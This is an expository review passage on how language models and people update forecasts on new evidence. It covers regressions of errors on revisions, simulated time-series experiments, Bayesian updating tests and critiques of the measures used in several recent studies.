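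In another experiment, Goel and colleagues gave all five of their agents the initial forecasts of the weakest agent. None recovered enough to match the score of an agent that made no forecasts, even though they were told as questions resolved that the forecasts were scoring badly. GPT-5.5 had started with a positive score when it made its own initial forecasts. The agents apparently gave the inherited forecasts too much weight, or failed to revise enough of them.

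The same agents sometimes updated too much. Some treated explanations they had written earlier as established facts and became overconfident. Agents without a written memory tended to move towards plausible but unsupported answers when a search found only weak or outdated evidence. So even if agents updated too little on average, individual updates could be too small or too large.

A tester can know how far a forecast should move when the events are simulated. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random events. They asked 24 models for the probability of a later development, revealed one true fact about what happened after the pause, and asked again. The correct new probability is how often the development occurred among the replays in which the fact was true.

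When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved in the right direction in 86% to 94% of cases. They often moved by the wrong amount, but showed no general tendency to move too much or too little. On average, the revised forecasts were slightly less accurate than the original ones. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, and the models saw only a summary of each game, so some of the error was unavoidable. Still, the high rate of moves in the right direction suggests that the low rates in EvolveCast are due more to its weak models, choice of headlines and scoring than to a general inability to tell good news from bad.

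### Agents that update step by step

One remedy is to make the model keep a record of its evidence. After each search, Murphy's agent writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. This imitates a Bayesian update, in which new evidence modifies the previous probability, but the language model chooses the new probability without applying a formula.

On market questions, the written record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. It also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but not GPT-5.4. Murphy could not determine why, but suggests the record may have made the forecasts more stable or led to better searches.

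One of the agent's runs shows how irregular its updates can be. The agent was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its probability started at 50%, fell to 5% after the first search, and rose to 65% when it found the executive order renaming the gulf. The probability stayed there through seven inconclusive steps. The agent then submitted 28% because it had decided that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not display the name in time. No new article prompted the final 37-point drop, so a tester who attributed it to the latest search result would have misjudged how the agent responds to evidence.

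Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A language model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings, λ, measures the strength of the evidence, and the update is

new log-odds = starting log-odds + α · (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

With α = 1, every search result counts as independent evidence. A smaller α reduces double counting. For the two copies of one report above, α = 0.5 gives the correct forecast of 56%. In Murphy's best explicit version, α was 0.35, so about three results counted as much as one independent result. This low value may also have compensated for ratings that exaggerated the strength of the evidence.

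On the same 80 questions and search results, this version had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting forecasts and 0.088 for the agent's ordinary judgement. It did worse than the ordinary judgement even though Murphy had chosen α on those same questions, which should have favoured the explicit version. A single discount is also crude, because it reduces the weight of independent reports as much as that of copies.

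Lu and Zhang tried a simpler method, making a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and taking the median. With genuine news, this improved one system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, mainly by removing the upward drift that came with more articles. The method prevents copies of an article from reinforcing one another within a single forecast, but each copy still adds a forecast to the median. It also can't combine two independent pieces of evidence into a stronger forecast than either supports alone.

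## Forecasting the next number in a series

Researchers who write the rule for a computer-generated series of numbers can calculate the best forecast at every step, whereas nobody knows exactly how far a headline should move a forecast. Economists have used such series to test people and, more recently, language models. The main tool is the previous section's regression of errors on revisions, where a positive slope indicates underreaction and a negative slope overreaction. The forecasts here are quantities, so the error is the actual number minus the forecast.

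### Why a group can look slower than its members

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) applied this regression to the average forecasts of professional forecasters and other groups. It found widespread evidence of "information rigidities", meaning that people receive news late or see it unclearly.

A group's average forecast can underreact even if no member does. Suppose 100 economists forecast growth of 2%, and a new report justifies raising that to 3%. Half read the report and move to 3%, while the others haven't seen it and stay at 2%. The average forecast rises by 0.5 points to 2.5%, and growth then exceeds it by 0.5 points on average, so the slope is 1, even though every economist gave the best forecast for what they had read. If a share s of the group misses each piece of news, the slope is s/(1 − s).

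A regression on the individual forecasts would give a slope of zero, because the economists who revised made no predictable error and those who didn't missed good news as often as bad. Real forecasters can show opposite faults at the two levels. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo and three colleagues (2020) found that individual professional forecasters overreacted to economic news.

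The same applies to AI systems that average several runs. Each of the ten agents in Bridgewater's system does its own searches, so if some find a news report and others miss it, the average may seem to underreact to the news even though every agent weighed its evidence correctly. Tests of how a model reacts to news should therefore use single runs.

### An experiment with a known right answer

Afrouzi and four colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, recruited about 207 people online and gave each a series that followed the rule

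x(t+1) = ρ · x(t) + shock.

ρ is the persistence of the series. At ρ = 0 each value is unrelated to the one before, and at ρ = 1 the best forecast is the latest value. The shocks had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw 40 past values on a graph and then played 40 rounds. In each round they forecast the next two values and then saw the first of them. They therefore forecast almost every value twice, first from two steps ahead and then from one step ahead. The difference between the two forecasts is the revision.

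Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10. The rational forecast is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so a forecast of 5 is an overreaction. If the previous value was 0, the earlier forecast of the same number would have been 0. The revision is then +5 and the average error is 2 − 5 = −3. Cases like this give a slope of −3/5, or −0.6. People overreacted, most strongly when ρ was low and the latest value was therefore least useful for predicting the next.

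Unlike the researchers, the participants didn't know ρ and had to estimate it from 40 numbers. Such an estimate is typically off by about 0.15. If ρ is actually 0, a forecaster who assumes it can't be negative will act on average as if it were slightly above 0.1, even when using the data perfectly. When persistence is low, slightly overestimating it is therefore not a sign of inefficiency.

### Language models in the same experiment

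Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated the experiment with six models from 2023 and 2024 that could read graphs. They used 100 series at each of six levels of ρ and asked for five rounds of forecasts per series. They measured "perceived persistence", or how strongly a model's forecasts move with the latest value. For example, a forecast of 5 after a value of 10 implies a perceived persistence of 0.5.

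In one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value. The models that Bini and colleagues classed as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated persistence, especially at low ρ, much as people do.

The larger models also exaggerated persistence in forecasts five steps ahead, but the measure may make this fault look worse than it is. The effect of the latest value after five steps is ρ⁵, so perceived persistence is the fifth root of the model's response. With ρ = 0.2 and a latest value of 10, the rational forecast is 0.003. A forecast of 0.3 would be almost as accurate, given shocks of around 20, but it implies perceived persistence of about 0.5.

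When the researchers told the models the form of the rule and that ρ lay between 0 and 1, the larger models' one-step forecasts became more biased. This is harder to excuse, because a forecaster should not do worse with more true information. The same information had made no difference to people.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested a newer open model, Qwen3-32B. They gave it the past values as text and asked for the next two changes in the series. They then ran the original regression of errors on revisions at six levels of ρ, with 1,248 observations at each level. The slope was negative at all six.

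| ρ | Original model | Warned about extrapolation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Telling the model it was "a sophisticated rational investor" hardly changed the slopes. Defining extrapolation bias in a paragraph and telling the model to avoid it helped more, mainly at high persistence, but every slope remained clearly negative.

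### Random variation can look like overreaction

These slopes are weaker evidence of overreaction than they seem. Random variation in a model's answers biases the regression towards overreaction, as the previous section described, and can produce a negative slope by itself. Suppose each forecast is the efficient one plus independent random variation with variance n, and write R for the variance of the efficient revisions. The slope is then

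b = −n / (R + 2n).

It approaches −0.5 as the random part grows relative to the real news.

In this experiment, an efficient forecaster who knows the persistence ρ revises by ρ times the latest shock, so efficient revisions have a standard deviation of 20ρ. These revisions are small when ρ is low, so random variation affects the slope most there. The table compares Qwen3-32B with an otherwise efficient forecaster whose answers each contain a random error with a standard deviation of 15.

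| ρ | Qwen3-32B | Efficient forecaster with random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Random variation alone nearly reproduces the whole pattern. This includes the stronger apparent overreaction in less persistent series, which Gao and colleagues consider the main similarity between language models and people.

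The researchers used a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so the variation can't come mainly from random sampling of words. But the model's answers can still be erratic if irrelevant details of the 40 numbers push them up or down, and this variation has the same effect in the regression as randomness.

The spread of the forecasts suggests that random variation is not the whole explanation. At ρ = 0.8 the forecasts had a standard deviation of 34.5, compared with about 31 for the efficient forecaster with random variation and about 33 for the series itself. At most levels, the model's forecasts varied about as much as the series, as they would if they mostly stayed close to the latest value. A forecaster that always repeated the latest value would have a slope of −(1 − ρ)/2, which is −0.5 at ρ = 0 and zero at ρ = 1. The actual slope at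 ρ = 1 was −0.26, so the model must also have extrapolated recent changes or answered erratically, and the regression does not show which.

At ρ = 0, the slope is a poor measure of how far the forecasts are from the correct ones. Earlier numbers don't help predict the next one, so all variation in the forecasts is error. But a forecaster whose answers vary randomly by 1 unit gets the same slope of −0.5 as one whose answers vary by 20. The standard deviation of the forecasts is more informative. Qwen3-32B's one-step forecasts should all have been zero, but their standard deviation was 18.9, which adds 357 to the unavoidable mean squared error of 400.

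Newer models may be more stable, but even slight variation matters when there is little news. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how optimistic chief financial officers would say they were on a scale from 0 to 100, and made each request three times. About 4% of the variance in the answers came from differences between answers to identical requests, a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. If efficient revisions had a standard deviation of 10 points, this variation would give a slope of only −0.08. If their standard deviation were also 3 points, the slope would be −0.33. The later section on chemistry experiments describes corrections for such noise.

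Bini and colleagues measured perceived persistence, which avoids this problem. They estimated it by regressing the forecast on the latest value, so random variation in the forecast makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The exaggerated persistence of the smaller models is therefore better evidence of overreaction than Qwen3-32B's slopes.

### What training changed

Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples in which the target answer was the rational forecast. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, typically less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

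None of the slopes differed significantly from zero on new series from the same six rules. The one-step forecasts themselves had improved. At ρ = 0, their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which reduced the avoidable squared error from 357 to 16.

The two-step forecasts remained poor. At ρ = 0 they had a standard deviation of 12.1, and their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, although the series averages zero. The regression does not show this bias because its outcome variable is the error of the one-step forecast, and its intercept absorbs any constant shift in the revisions. A tester who looked only at the slopes would conclude that the training had removed the problem.

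The experiment also gives little evidence about whether learning to forecast artificial series improves a model's other forecasts. The test series were new, but they followed the rules used in training. Gao and colleagues also reduced extrapolation in forecasts of stock returns, but they did so by training the model separately on stock data.

### Stock returns

For the stock test, Gao and colleagues gave the model twelve monthly returns of an S&P 500 company, without the company's name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. The original model extrapolated strongly. A return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised its forecast by 3.9 points, while the actual return in the next month tended to be about 0.5 points lower. Random variation can't explain this because it would not be correlated with past returns. This is better evidence than the slopes from the artificial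 series that Qwen3-32B gives too much weight to recent numbers.

The researchers trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. After training, the model no longer extrapolated. The same 10-point difference now lowered its forecast by 1.2 points, more than twice the actual reversal. Its forecasts also became much too optimistic, rising from an average of 1.1% a month to 2.9%, while actual returns averaged 1.1%.

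Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found similar extrapolation in GPT-4o. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where investors ranked ten stocks by expected return over the next week. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns without company names. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the investors. Actual returns tended to reverse, so stocks ranked higher for their recent gains tended to do slightly worse the next week. The pattern was much the same for weeks after the model's training data ended.

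The extrapolation does not seem specific to the stock market. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the same returns as changes in companies' cash flow, the model extrapolated about as strongly. They also simulated market returns with autocorrelations (correlations between one month's return and the next) ranging from −0.9 to 0.9. GPT-4o's forecasts responded almost equally strongly to the latest month's return across this range, so the model hardly adjusted to how persistent the series was.

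GPT-4o could easily summarise the evidence on short-term reversals when asked, so the relevant knowledge was in its information set, but its forecasts did not reflect it. In a test on the whole stock market, the most effective prompt, which included a summary of research on investors' tendency to extrapolate, reduced the weight its forecasts put on the latest month by only about a third.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's estimates of uncertainty by giving it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asking for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next one. The range contained the actual return in 69% of 485 usable answers. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow mainly at the top, with 19% of returns above them and 11% below. It still did far better than chief financial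 officers in an earlier survey, whose 80% ranges for the market's return contained the outcome 36% of the time.

The model forecast an average return of 2.0% a month, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. Its forecasts were significantly higher than the past returns, but their difference from the actual returns could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Chen and colleagues say that an earlier run with 10,000 prompts found a highly significant difference from actual returns.

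### Should forecasts be as large as the outcomes?

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested more recent models on forecasts dated from May 2025 to June 2026. The models could look up prices and news from before each date before forecasting a stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. The median ratio of forecast to actual return, ignoring signs, was 0.37 for Claude Fable 5, 0.39 for GPT-5.6 and 0.44 for GLM-5.3. Guo and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were too small.

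But rational forecasts of noisy outcomes should be smaller than the outcomes. If a stock is equally likely to gain 6% or lose 4%, the rational forecast is a gain of 1%, which is a sixth or a quarter of the size of the actual change. When an efficient forecast explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes, its standard deviation is √R² times that of the outcomes, so a ratio of 0.4 would require an R² of about 16%. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, past returns explained less than 1% of the variation in the next month's returns, after allowing for differences between companies and months. News may improve predictions, but forecasts 0.4 times as large as the outcomes could easily be too large.

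The study's scoring rule favors forecasts of large changes. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero, and one in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how close its size is to the outcome's. For the stock above, a forecast of +6% has an expected score of 50, while the rational forecast of +1% has an expected score of only about 14, even though the expected squared error of the +6% forecast is twice as large. After Guo and colleagues trained two models with this score as the reward, the ratios rose from 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.79 and 0.86. The models learned to make the forecasts that this score rewards, which are not necessarily more efficient.

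The choice of questions also favoured large forecasts. The researchers kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported the price move that followed, leaving 130 of 412 candidates in the last test period. A forecaster could not have known in advance which cases would qualify. On all 412 candidates, the better trained model's score fell from 54 to 35.

Guo and colleagues also call the models optimistic because the three leading ones predicted gains in about 70% of cases, while only 51% of the stocks rose. The argument about size does not affect this finding, since shrinking a forecast doesn't change its sign. But the comparison does not prove bias, because a rational forecaster who expected nearly every stock to gain a little would predict a gain nearly every time, even if only 51% rose. The average signed error would be a better test of bias.

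The leading models also did 15 to 45 points worse in later test periods, while a simple rule based on recent price trends scored about the same throughout. The models came out between June and August 2026, after many of the earlier outcomes were known, so leakage may have improved their earlier scores.

### Forecasts of the economy

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) is an early study of whose beliefs a model's forecasts resemble. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 a sample of 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021, and asked whether the news in each article would raise or lower a quantity such as share prices or inflation. Subtracting the share of "decrease" answers from the share of "increase" answers gave an index of expectations for that quantity. The index of stock market expectations moved with surveys of investors and chief financial officers,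 tended to be high after good returns, and was negatively correlated with future returns.

Bybee also reported that the model's economic expectations matched the underreaction of professional forecasters. That regression used the professionals' errors, so it did not test the model's own efficiency. A positive relation means the professionals could have improved their forecasts by giving more weight to the news behind the index. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) used a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, to repeat the comparison with surveys and found broadly similar correlations for 13 of 14 variables.

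Current models with web search forecast economic statistics about as well as professionals do. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had four models estimate 16 American statistics every hour in the weeks or months before their official release. The models could not have memorised the figures, because nobody had published them yet. Over six months, GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's survey of economists on an overall score weighted towards statistics that move share prices.

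That score measures accuracy, but the hourly estimates could also be used in an error-on-revision test, since each series of revisions ends in a published figure. But most hours have little or no relevant news, so hourly changes may be mostly noise, and the slope could be close to −0.5 even for a model that handles news well. If the test compared forecasts from before and after a major data release, real news would account for more of each revision.

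## Updating where Bayes' rule gives the right answer

If a forecaster starts from a known probability and sees evidence of known strength, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability it should move to. A tester can then check each answer without waiting for an outcome or worrying that the model has memorised the outcome. The tester can also see whether a wrong answer comes from misusing the evidence or the starting probability, which the regression of errors on revisions cannot show.

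### Weights on the prior and the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to give the posterior odds, those after the evidence. In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

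The Grether regression, named after the economist David Grether, gives each term a weight:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio.

Both weights equal one for a Bayesian. A β below one means underreaction to the evidence, and a β above one means overreaction. An α below one means the forecaster underweights the prior, which is often called base-rate neglect.

Suppose the prior is 50% and the evidence is four times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the correct answer is 80%. A forecaster with a β of 0.5 treats the evidence as only twice as likely (the square root of four) and answers 67%. The weight on the prior makes no difference in this example because the log-odds of 50% are zero, but it matters a lot when the prior is 10%.

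| Prior | Correct answer | With β = 0.5 | With α = 0.5 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 31% | 18% | 57% | 40% |

In the bottom right cell, the forecaster gives the evidence only half its proper weight but still appears to overreact, moving from 10% to 40% when the correct answer is 31%. Estimating α and β together, over questions with different priors, separates errors in weighting the evidence from errors in weighting the prior.

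Random variation in the answers also does less harm than in the previous section's regression. The tester sets the prior and the likelihood ratio, so noise affects only the dependent variable. If the noise averages zero in log-odds, it makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are a problem because their log-odds are infinite.

### Weak and strong evidence

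Most experiments of this kind have found that people underreact. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that this is because researchers rarely used weak evidence. They told 500 participants that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability, showed them one card from it, and asked how likely each deck was to be the one picked. If diamonds made up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, a diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 55%. The larger share ranged from 50.5% to about 95%, and the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward.

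Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the moves varied too little with the strength of the evidence. On average, the results fitted the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the size of the log likelihood ratio.

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the formula | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
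| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The same person can therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A single β fitted to these five cases would be about 0.7, because the cases with strong evidence have the largest log-odds and influence the fit most. A tester who reported only that number would miss the overreaction to weak evidence.

Augenblick and colleagues attribute both faults to imprecise impressions of the evidence. People can easily tell which deck a diamond favours, but they have only a rough impression of how strongly. They therefore adjust that impression towards a moderate strength, as anyone should with an imprecise measurement, and so overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. As this account predicts, the pattern was more pronounced among people who had less experience of the task and among those who felt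 less certain of their answers. On this account, people could be making the best use of an imprecise impression, even though their answers are inefficient given the numbers on the screen.

The same pattern appears outside card games. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth. In betting and options markets, prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end. But Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence.

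### Whether language models do the same

There is much less evidence on language models, and the closest test comes from poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B estimate an opponent's hand and compared 1,084 of its estimates with two Bayesian calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The estimates were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation, and the difference was statistically clear. This may mean that the model made too little use of the actions as evidence. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model systematically fails to match the size of its updates to the strength of the evidence, and they report severe base-rate neglect. But an average distance can't show whether the model overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence, as people do. The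 calculation that includes actions also depends on assumptions about how the opponent bets.

Bini and colleagues also asked twelve models ten classic questions about beliefs, including tests for neglect of base rates and sample size. Each model answered each question 100 times. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were rational on each of the ten questions. The same was true of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight questions, Llama 3 70B on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on only two. The researchers classified answers as rational, human-like or neither, so the results don't show how far off the wrong answers were. The questions also didn't vary the strength of evidence in small steps, which a test for the human pattern would require.

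*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors of GPT-4o and a Claude model with those that Bayes' rule implied from the models' own stated priors and likelihoods, and found them close. In a related experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite because it had given the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. The posterior for the other hypothesis should then be 100%, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's were below 95%. Rounding is a more likely explanation than underreaction to very strong evidence, since a model may answer 0% for something that is very improbable but possible.

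### Why a correlation misses underreaction

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) studied whether larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update. It used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and read their token probabilities instead of asking them for a number.

In one example, a conversation about literature, the researchers measured the model's probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words after "My favourite author is". They then added a remark that the speaker preferred "social observers" and measured again. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of Austen against Shakespeare. For the expected update, they reversed the order and divided the probability of the remark after the speaker had named Austen by its probability after the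 speaker had named Shakespeare. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log likelihood ratio, is the expected update. For a Bayesian, the two updates are equal.

GPT-4o wrote the material, which covered ten categories and gave 6,460 comparisons for each model. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. The table also shows the gradient, the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates. Each cell gives the value for a smaller model first, then for a larger one from the same family.

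| Family | Parameters, billions | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14, 1.6 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21, 12 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7, 10.3 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2, 8.0 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1, 14.8 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 |

The BCC rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it measured the size of the errors rather than a correlation.

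The choice of measure matters because a correlation doesn't measure whether a model's updates are the right size. Suppose a model always moves a third of the correct distance in log-odds. Starting from 50%, it answers 61% when the correct answer is 80%, and 72% when the correct answer is 94%. Its BCC is still exactly one. The BCC can therefore show that a model responds more to strong evidence than to weak evidence, but it cannot detect underreaction.

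The gradient was below one half for all ten models in the table. In the GPT-2 family, the larger model had a higher BCC but a lower gradient. Imran and colleagues do not establish why the gradients were low, but they suspect it has to do with the remarks being much less probable than the names.

Measurement noise is another possible cause, because noise in the expected updates flattens the fitted line. If the noise in the two kinds of update is independent, the true gradient can be no larger than the measured gradient divided by the square of the BCC. This limit is 0.87 for the larger Qwen model and below one for eight of the ten models, so noise alone is unlikely to account for the underreaction. The test measures only how the models continue an invented conversation, so it is less certain that they would underreact if asked for a probability.

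*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports both the correlation and the slope for Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. The slope was about one in the early rounds but later fell below one, which means the model increasingly underreacted.

### Two pieces of economic news

The Kalman filter applies Bayes' rule to a quantity that one can measure only with noise, such as the growth rate of an economy. In its simplest form,

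new estimate = old estimate + K × (signal − old estimate).

The gain K lies between zero and one and is larger for more reliable signals. If the old estimate is 3%, the signal is 5% and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 4%. When two signals measure the same quantity, the weights on the old estimate and the two signals still sum to one, and the new estimate normally lies within the range of these three values.

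In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) compared language models with this standard in 720 trials. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to act as either the manager of a household's finances or the chief executive of a firm. The model's baseline expectation for growth in income or profit was 3%. It then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%, and gave a new forecast. They ran each combination of model, role and news 30 times.

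For GPT-4o in the household role, Wang and Liu estimated weights of 0.48 on the baseline, 0.65 on personal news and 0.54 on national news. These sum to 1.67, and Wang and Liu treat any sum other than one as irrational. But the baseline was 3% in every trial, so the data can't show how the forecasts depend on it. The 0.48 is the average forecast, 1.43%, divided by 3. A model that gave the baseline full weight but forecast about 1.6 points too low would get the same 0.48.

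The forecasts look too large by the filter's standard. When both pieces of news were +5%, GPT-4o's household forecast averaged 7.0%, higher than the baseline and both signals. This is an overreaction if the news measures the growth rate the model has to forecast. But a model could also read the news as a change to add to the baseline, which would make a forecast of up to about 8% sensible. DeepSeek-V3 apparently read it this way in the chief executive role, because it answered exactly 8% all 30 times. The prompts also gave no information about how reliable either signal was, so no particular set of weights is correct.

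The same ambiguity affects Wang and Liu's attempt to train the fault away. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from a filter with weights of 0.4 on the baseline, 0.4 on the model's own news and 0.2 on national news. With a baseline of 3% and both signals at +5%, that filter gives 4.2%. The trained model, in the household role, always answered 6%, which is 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5. It had learned the weights on the news but added the weighted news to the whole baseline. Wang and Liu conclude that training reduced the irrationality without eliminating it, but the model may simply have interpreted the news differently.

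They also conclude that two signals weaken each other, because the product of the signals had a negative coefficient for most combinations of model and role. This is true when both signals are positive, but when both are negative, their product is still positive, so the negative coefficient lowers the forecast further and strengthens the reaction.

The effect of the assigned role is also uncertain. Wang and Liu found that chief executives gave more weight than households to national news, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave more weight to both kinds of news in the chief executive role. Gemini's published average forecasts as chief executive are identical to those for the untrained Qwen model and don't match the weights estimated for either model, which suggests a copying error.

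### The same evidence in a different order

Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence arrives in, so researchers can test a model's updating without knowing the correct probability. If a model reads the same evidence in two orders and gives different final probabilities, at least one of those probabilities is inefficient. The same is true when its probabilities for an event and its negation don't sum to 100%.

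Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records cover 1674 to 1913. They split the evidence in each trial into separate items and had a model, acting as the court, convict or acquit after each of three rounds. They put the evidence most favourable to conviction first in one version and last in the other.

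After the first round, GPT-5, instructed to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases when the prosecution's best evidence came first and in 22% when it came last. The two versions had shown the model different evidence by then, so this gap is not an order effect. Only the third round is a fair comparison. Cheng and colleagues report that both large and small models still convicted more often in that round when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They attribute this to a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with a view they have already formed.

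Verdicts are a coarse measure of this bias. If a model convicts when its probability of guilt is above some threshold, a small change in that probability can change the verdict in a close case, so a large gap in conviction rates need not mean a large gap in probabilities. Rearranging testimony can also make it harder to follow. In the trial of a man accused of robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote, one item of evidence was her statement that she had not been drunk. A reader who sees this before her account of the robbery may not understand why it matters.

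Cheng and colleagues also calculated approximate Bayesian probabilities for trials in which the items of evidence seemed independent. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with these probabilities, but this is again weak evidence about the size of the updates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the strength of each item, so the "right answer" depended partly on another model's opinion, although human raters largely agreed with its ratings.

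The weights in the Grether regression also depend on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to use a β above one, its first-round conviction rate rose from 22% to 40% in the version that began with the evidence least favourable to conviction. A β estimated under one set of instructions therefore may not describe how the model updates under others.

### Textbook exercises and real news

Problems precise enough to have a known right answer often resemble textbook exercises. A correct answer may therefore show only that the model recognised the problem and applied Bayes' rule, not that it would update correctly on a news report. Bini and colleagues took their questions from well-known psychology papers, some from the 1970s, and the models' training data probably included discussions of those papers.

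*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gave ChatGPT an old laboratory task with two urns, one containing two light balls and one dark ball, and the other the reverse. The model saw one ball and had to give the probability that it came from each urn. One version of the prompt allowed the model to reason first and another prohibited this, so any difference between the answers shows how much it relies on explicit calculation. If both urns are equally likely at the start, the correct probability for the urn the ball favours is 67%, close to the point where people switch from overreaction to underreaction. Testing for overreaction to weak evidence would require urns with more similar contents.

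A model may judge probabilities correctly but not use them in its recommendations. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, did a laboratory investment task. Their probabilities were close to those from Bayes' rule, but irrelevant cues still changed their investment advice. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes a way to measure how a model's beliefs affect what it does. The model would choose a series of experiments, and both its beliefs and its discoveries would be compared with those of an exact Bayesian calculation.

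Card and urn problems differ from real forecasting mainly in that they supply the likelihood ratio. A forecaster reading the news has to judge how much more likely a headline would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't, and models can be bad at this. Murphy asked a language model directly for the log likelihood ratio of a set of search results. The model exaggerated the strength of the evidence and often got the sign wrong, counting evidence for an event as evidence against it or the reverse. Such a model could have an α and a β of exactly one in the card experiment and still move its forecasts the wrong way on real news.

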